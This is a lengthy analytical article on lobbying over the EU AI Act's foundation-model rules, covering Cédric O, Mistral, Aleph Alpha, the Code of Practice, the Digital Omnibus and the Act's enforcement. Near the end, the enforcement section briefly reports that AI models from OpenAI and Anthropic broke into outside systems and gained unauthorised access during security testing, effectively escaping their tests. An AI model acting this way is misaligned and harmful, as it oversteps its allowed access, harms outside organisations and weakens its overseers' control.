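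In May 2026, the rapporteur of an Assemblée nationale inquiry suggested to O, who was under oath, that his position had shifted with his job. O replied that his views had not changed by "one iota" and that the provisions he objected to had entered the Act only in September 2023. His claim about the timing is doubtful, since the executives' letter attacked duties on foundation models that Parliament had already adopted in June. He may have meant the tiers based on computing power, which came up that autumn and which he criticised at length in the hearing. His claim that his views had not changed is more plausible. A minister can want more regulation of technology in general, as O did when he negotiated the EU's laws on online platforms, and still object to rules on models. He also told the inquiry that he regretted the postponement of the Act's high-risk duties, although they would burden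 his new company, which makes educational AI products.

Whether O had a conflict of interest is a separate question from whether he was consistent. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP) barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government or owning shares in technology companies after he left office. The group also mentions a reported gain of €23 million on his Mistral shares. If the ban was as broad as the group describes, it is hard to see how he could have held them. But the group cites no HATVP finding that he broke its conditions, and whether he did depends on their exact terms.

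The case that O turned the French government against the rules has a similar gap. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, gives him a "key role" in France's opposition. That is plausible given his contacts. The joint research documents his position, connections and public statements, but no conversation in which he asked a minister to oppose the rules.

### Was Mistral working for Microsoft?

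In February 2024, weeks after the political agreement on the Act, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and Mistral would train and distribute its models on Microsoft's servers. The timing was embarrassing for Mistral, which had argued for its freedom to compete with American companies.

The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. As Corporate Europe Observatory retells it, many people involved in the Act had noticed that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, in breach of lobbying transparency rules.

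In June, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks had taken "some months of work". If we count back from February, the talks were probably under way in the decisive weeks of November and December. They are unlikely to have started by the time of the executives' letter the previous summer, when Mistral was already opposing rules on models.

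So Mistral may have had an undisclosed interest at the end of the negotiations, and governments that were defending a European champion would have wanted to know about it. But this does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. The investment was small beside the €105 million Mistral had raised within weeks of its founding. The two companies' demands also differed, since Microsoft had offered to accept rules for the most capable models. And if Mistral was lobbying on Microsoft's behalf, the result was poor for Microsoft. By Corporate Europe Observatory's own account, the only model in the world that met the threshold for the stricter duties when the research appeared was GPT-4, which belonged to Microsoft's partner OpenAI.

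HATVP later published *Liste (non exhaustive) des représentants d’intérêts* (2025), which lists organisations that had lobbied in France for the American technology giants and their subsidiaries between 2020 and 2024. Mistral is not on the list, but this is weak evidence that it did not lobby for them, because the list is explicitly non-exhaustive and is unlikely to include an informal favour.

Mensch, who also testified under oath, a day before O, described the relationship with the American companies quite differently. He said in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Arthur Mensch* (2026) that he and his co-founders had started Mistral to counter an emerging oligopoly. He added that American companies have many more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral does, and that they win. The watchdogs would agree, but Mensch drew the opposite conclusion from theirs, that Europe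 should have fewer and simpler rules, because each new one gives the big companies something else to lobby over.

### Did the lobbying change the governments' position?

The watchdogs express little doubt in their public statements. In the joint press release from Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), LobbyControl's Felix Duffy said that Aleph Alpha's privileged access "led to a watering down of the rules". LobbyControl was more careful in its longer EU report a few weeks later. It described the technology companies' methods but said that these do not guarantee success, citing the Digital Markets Act as a law that stayed ambitious under public pressure.

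The watchdogs also changed their minds about who was mainly responsible. During the December trilogue, Corporate Europe Observatory called the three governments' turnaround "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". Three months later, it said Mistral and Aleph Alpha had played the decisive part, and repeated the report that Big Tech's efforts had waned. Both groups of companies could have contributed, but the researchers were probably reasoning backwards from the outcome, since they explained it in two different ways within three months.

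The watchdogs' best evidence is that Aleph Alpha and Microsoft both argued for regulating applications rather than models, the same approach as in the non-paper. The timing also fits, because Aleph Alpha's meetings took place in the six months before Germany took its position. But the Commission's original proposal was already based on regulating applications, so German officials could have got the idea from the draft law rather than from a company.

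The governments' own ambitions are an even bigger difficulty. In April 2023, before the series of meetings with Aleph Alpha, an internal memo from Habeck's ministry (the BMWK) recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press. Corporate Europe Observatory rightly quotes this as an example of politicians' fear of missing out, but the memo also suggests that the ministry was looking for a company to support before the company came to lobby. Italy is even harder to explain, because it signed the non-paper although the watchdogs name no Italian start-up with comparable access.

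The German government remained reluctant after the companies had obtained most of their concessions. In January 2024, the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband, 2024) expressed surprise that the government's approval of the final text was in doubt. The association disliked parts of the Act, but warned that its failure might do more damage by causing months of uncertainty. If lobbying by AI companies had been all that moved the government, its resistance would probably have faded by then.

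France's conduct fits the watchdogs' account better, because it turned against rules like those it had proposed in 2022 only after Mistral was founded. But ChatGPT was also released between the proposal and the reversal, and it made AI a matter of industrial policy in other countries too.

The most likely explanation is that ministers wanted a European champion, asked the candidates what they needed, and were told that rules on models would ruin them. If so, the start-ups did have influence, because they turned a vague wish to support industry into a specific demand. LobbyControl points out that such influence is easy to use, since four member states with at least 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council. Lobbyists who convince the French and German governments already have most of the support they need.

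Better evidence would be a German or French draft from before a meeting and another from after it, with the company's request added in the second. Journalists and campaigners can sometimes get such papers from the Commission, and Lora Verheecke successfully requested documents on a later meeting about the Act (*Meeting between Werner Stengg and Mistral AI on the AI Act*). But the dispute over foundation models took place in the Council, where national governments negotiate much more secretively.

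### Lobbying for the rules

Supporters of binding rules, such as the Future of Life Institute, were lobbying too. LobbyControl is itself listed in the German lobby register. The European Trade Union Confederation and the consumer organisation BEUC each had slightly more meetings with the Commission's leadership than Google did, counting meetings on all subjects over the Commission's whole term.

On AI, however, the two sides were far from equal. Civil society organisations, from digital-rights groups to those worried about catastrophe, together had 21 meetings with the top of the Commission in 2023, while Google alone had ten by the autumn. The campaigners also had no product whose costs depended on the result. This makes their motives easier to judge, although it doesn't make the campaigners right.

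O nevertheless credits one of their campaigns with great influence. He told the inquiry that the Commission "woke up" and decided to regulate large models after "Elon Musk's letter" about the risks of AI. He almost certainly meant the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, signed by Musk, which called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. His account shares the watchdogs' weakness of inferring a cause from the order of events. It also omits the Council's 2022 proposals, some of which France drafted while he was still a minister.

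Corporate Europe Observatory believes that the talk of catastrophe had the opposite effect. In *Byte by byte* it complained that the focus on existential risk helped the big technology companies by distracting attention from the harm that AI was already doing. It argued that this focus also gave their executives a reason to meet political leaders and let them look responsible by making voluntary commitments about the distant future. Executives did have such meetings. Google's Sundar Pichai, for example, agreed with Commissioner Thierry Breton to work on a voluntary "AI Pact" to cover the period before the Act applied.

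But the complaint does not fit the Future of Life Institute's conduct in this dispute, because the institute rejected voluntary codes and demanded binding duties for the same companies. Corporate Europe Observatory even relied on research by The Future Society, another group concerned about the most advanced models, for its estimate that about ten providers would fall into the strictest tier.

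## What reached the law, and what have these groups done since?

The December 2023 talks ended after about 36 hours with binding duties for every maker of a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model and heavier ones for makers of the most capable models. France, Germany and Italy failed to secure self-regulation, but Parliament gave up most of what it wanted for ordinary models. Since then, the same groups have fought over how strictly and how soon to apply the duties.

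### The adopted rules

The *Article 53* page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act lists four main duties for all providers. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. It must tell downstream developers enough about the model's capabilities and limits for them to meet their own obligations. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. The first two duties do not apply to open-source models whose weights and architecture are public, unless they have systemic risk. This answers most of LAION's objection without exempting a company that openly releases one of the most powerful models.

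A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A common rule of thumb estimates this number by multiplying the model's parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 10 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, but would exceed it with 20 trillion tokens.

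The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter tier if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must update the threshold as technology changes. This gave Parliament and the Council each part of what they wanted, and gave Bengio a criterion that regulators could refine.

*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers in the stricter tier four more duties. They must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

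Codes of practice survived in a smaller role than in the non-paper, which proposed a code in place of the law. A provider can follow a code to show that it complies, until a European technical standard replaces the code. A provider that doesn't follow one has to show in some other adequate way that it complies.

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €50 million, although the Commission has to keep each fine proportionate.

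The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines did not apply until a year later (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

| | Parliament's Article 28b | The three governments' non-paper | The researchers' letters of November 2023 | Adopted Act |
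|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All, with the same duties | All, with the same duties | All, with stricter duties for the most capable | All, with stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| Documentation | For authorities and downstream developers | Public model card | Part of the basic tier they supported | For the AI Office and downstream developers, with an open-source exemption |
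| Reducing risks | Required for every model | Not required | Required for severe risks | Required only for models with systemic risk |
| Legal force | Law with penalties | Codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Binding law instead of self-regulation | Law with fines, and a code as one way to comply |

### Did the negotiators delete most of the duties?

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that the negotiators had deleted most of Parliament's binding obligations, such as fundamental rights checks, and that "only a set of transparency rules remains" for models below the computing threshold.

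The verdict is about right for those models. Their makers do not have to reduce risks, examine datasets for bias, reach an appropriate level of interpretability, run a quality management system or register the model in an EU database. Parliament's proposed duty to save energy was replaced by a duty to record how much energy development consumes. The summary of training data did become broader, and it now covers all content rather than only copyrighted material. If the model behind the 200 recruitment products in the earlier example were below the threshold, its maker would have to describe the model's limits to the 200 firms but would not have to correct its bias.

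The verdict is too harsh for the most capable models. Their makers have to assess and reduce systemic risks, which the Act defines to include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights. But the risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities and able to spread on a large scale, so a bias that small models share might not qualify.

The group also called the deal a major victory for Big Tech. That is hard to reconcile with the stricter tier, because Google had asked the negotiators to reject it and it applies mainly to Google and its rivals. Microsoft had offered to accept rules for the most capable models if the rest were exempt, but it did not get that exemption. A year later, Corporate Europe Observatory made the milder and more accurate claim that the negotiators had "severely watered down" most of the obligations.

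Mistral's Arthur Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis called it "fine". They had good reason to be content if GPT-4 was then the only model above the threshold, because none of the stricter duties applied to their companies. Mensch still objected to any rule that might make him disclose business secrets, although the duty to inform downstream developers expressly protects trade secrets.

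### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify which systemic risks a provider has to test for, or how. The AI Office left these details to a Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts drafted after hearing from companies, academics, governments and campaigners, so lobbyists who had lost an argument in 2023 could raise it again during the drafting.

On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of the drafting, based on interviews with insiders and lobby papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model providers had their own workshops with the experts. Nearly half of the providers on the reported list of invitees were US companies. Some 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to sources, never received the promised minutes.

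In their own meetings, these organisations submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which the AI Office should answer. They couldn't unmute themselves and could react to other speakers only with emojis. Civil society got one workshop, after the third draft, when the organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

Google had complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Those participants did include far more organisations, but they did not have more access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain suggested that the process could still be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society.

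The investigation's best evidence concerns the list of risks. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to assess, from "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the first list to the second, and the experts moved it in the third draft. They also softened the copyright rules that the companies disliked. A duty to carry out copyright checks on third-party datasets became a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them.

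This is the before-and-after evidence that the watchdogs lacked for 2023, so their case that lobbying changed the text is much stronger. It still isn't conclusive, because the experts were under pressure from several sides. Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the US government's mission to the EU had written to the Commission to push back against the Code. The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or that both copied from a trade association.

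Others had objected to the third draft before the investigation appeared. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that the Act's recitals name harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. Members of the European Parliament urged Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, to reject the Code if necessary, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The civil-society participants argued in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that if a provider can choose not to assess a risk, it can also claim to have nothing to tell downstream developers about it.

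### The consultants

The two watchdogs also looked into the contractors that helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, a French consultancy, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third, the think tank CEPS, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

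On 4 June 2025, the groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Commission had not answered their questions before the April investigation appeared, and in June the groups said it still had not responded, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

The connections are real, but the groups show only that a conflict of interest was possible. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be politically problematic. According to the insiders, the contractors organised meetings and summarised written comments, while the experts wrote the Code. A contractor could play down an inconvenient comment in a summary, but the investigation gives no example of this.

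### What the final Code kept, and who signed it

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, more than two months late. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. These providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to that list. Providers must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide whether such a risk is systemic. The Code thus gave the researchers who feared catastrophic misuse more than it gave the digital-rights groups.

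More than 25 companies signed, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Aleph Alpha is also on the Commission's list of signatories. Elon Musk's xAI was the only company to sign in part, accepting just the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign.

In February 2026, the Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after an MEP complained that the Code lets providers leave out energy data that the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies* (2026).

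### The campaign for delay

A week before the Code appeared, Mistral, Airbus and dozens of other European companies asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years, for both GPAI models and high-risk systems. Civil-society groups wrote to the Commission to oppose any reopening of the law. The Commission refused to pause, and the GPAI duties took effect in August as planned. Mistral still signed the Code, as a company that dislikes a law may do if signing is the easiest way to comply.

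The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that the Commission now aimed to cut red tape and close the EU's innovation gap with competitors, as former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had recommended in 2024. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and AI.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the package with the demands of the large technology companies and their trade associations, and concluded that Big Tech had shaped it (LobbyControl, *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights*). Comparing texts is a better method than counting meetings, but a match doesn't prove who persuaded the Commission, because Draghi and many European manufacturers had also been asking for simpler rules. Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will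 roll back our rights* (2026) likewise described the process as deregulation to benefit business.

The part of the package on AI became law on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. It delayed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment, 16 months later than before. The rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later.

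The amendment did not postpone the duties on GPAI models. It strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for most AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

In 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted Europe to regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. By late 2026, the rules on models applied, but most of those on high-risk applications had been delayed. The digital-rights groups had more to lose from the delay than the AI researchers, because it affects software that decides who gets a job or a loan.

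### Enforcement

The European Commission began enforcing the GPAI rules on 2 August 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The AI Office can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market. It also opened a channel for downstream developers to report model makers, similar to the one the three governments had suggested for breaches of their codes. The Commission says it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its powers if those are not enough.

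The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received requests, mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mätzler, whose firm represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. Such requests can lead to a formal investigation.

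In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken into a popular platform for programmers during security testing, and Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies by October, but that it was uncertain whether the Act covers models that escape from a test.

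The Act is ambiguous about models that have not been released. Its definition of a GPAI model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release, but providers of models with systemic risk must address risks that may stem from a model's development. The incidents support the researchers' 2023 argument, because nobody had put the models to a high-risk use. They also show a possible gap in the law, which mostly starts to apply when a company releases its product.

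### Watchdogs and champions

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl put the technology industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Spending rose much more after the fight over foundation models than before it. The totals cover every subject these companies lobby on, and they depend on what the companies declare.

The watchdogs have also turned their attention to the people and bodies that apply the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudswoman about the drafting of technical standards for AI, the subject of the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In June 2026, both groups joined Transparency International EU and The Good Lobby in questioning the appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as the Commission's AI envoy. Snabe chairs the supervisory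 board of Siemens, whose chief executive had signed the 2023 letter against Parliament's text. The Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into the appointment on 10 September, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026).

On 16 September, Germany's champion, Aleph Alpha, agreed to merge with the Canadian company Cohere. The combined company will be called Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Aleph Alpha had already moved from developing frontier models, the most capable of their time, to software that helps customers use AI. Its 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场*). With so little income, it would have struggled to pay for ever larger models under any law, and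 it gave them up even though the final Act suited it.

CFi.CN reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Cédric O had warned in 2023 that rules on foundation models might end European technological sovereignty. Mistral has grown quickly with such rules on the books, but they are milder than those O opposed, and the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2026.
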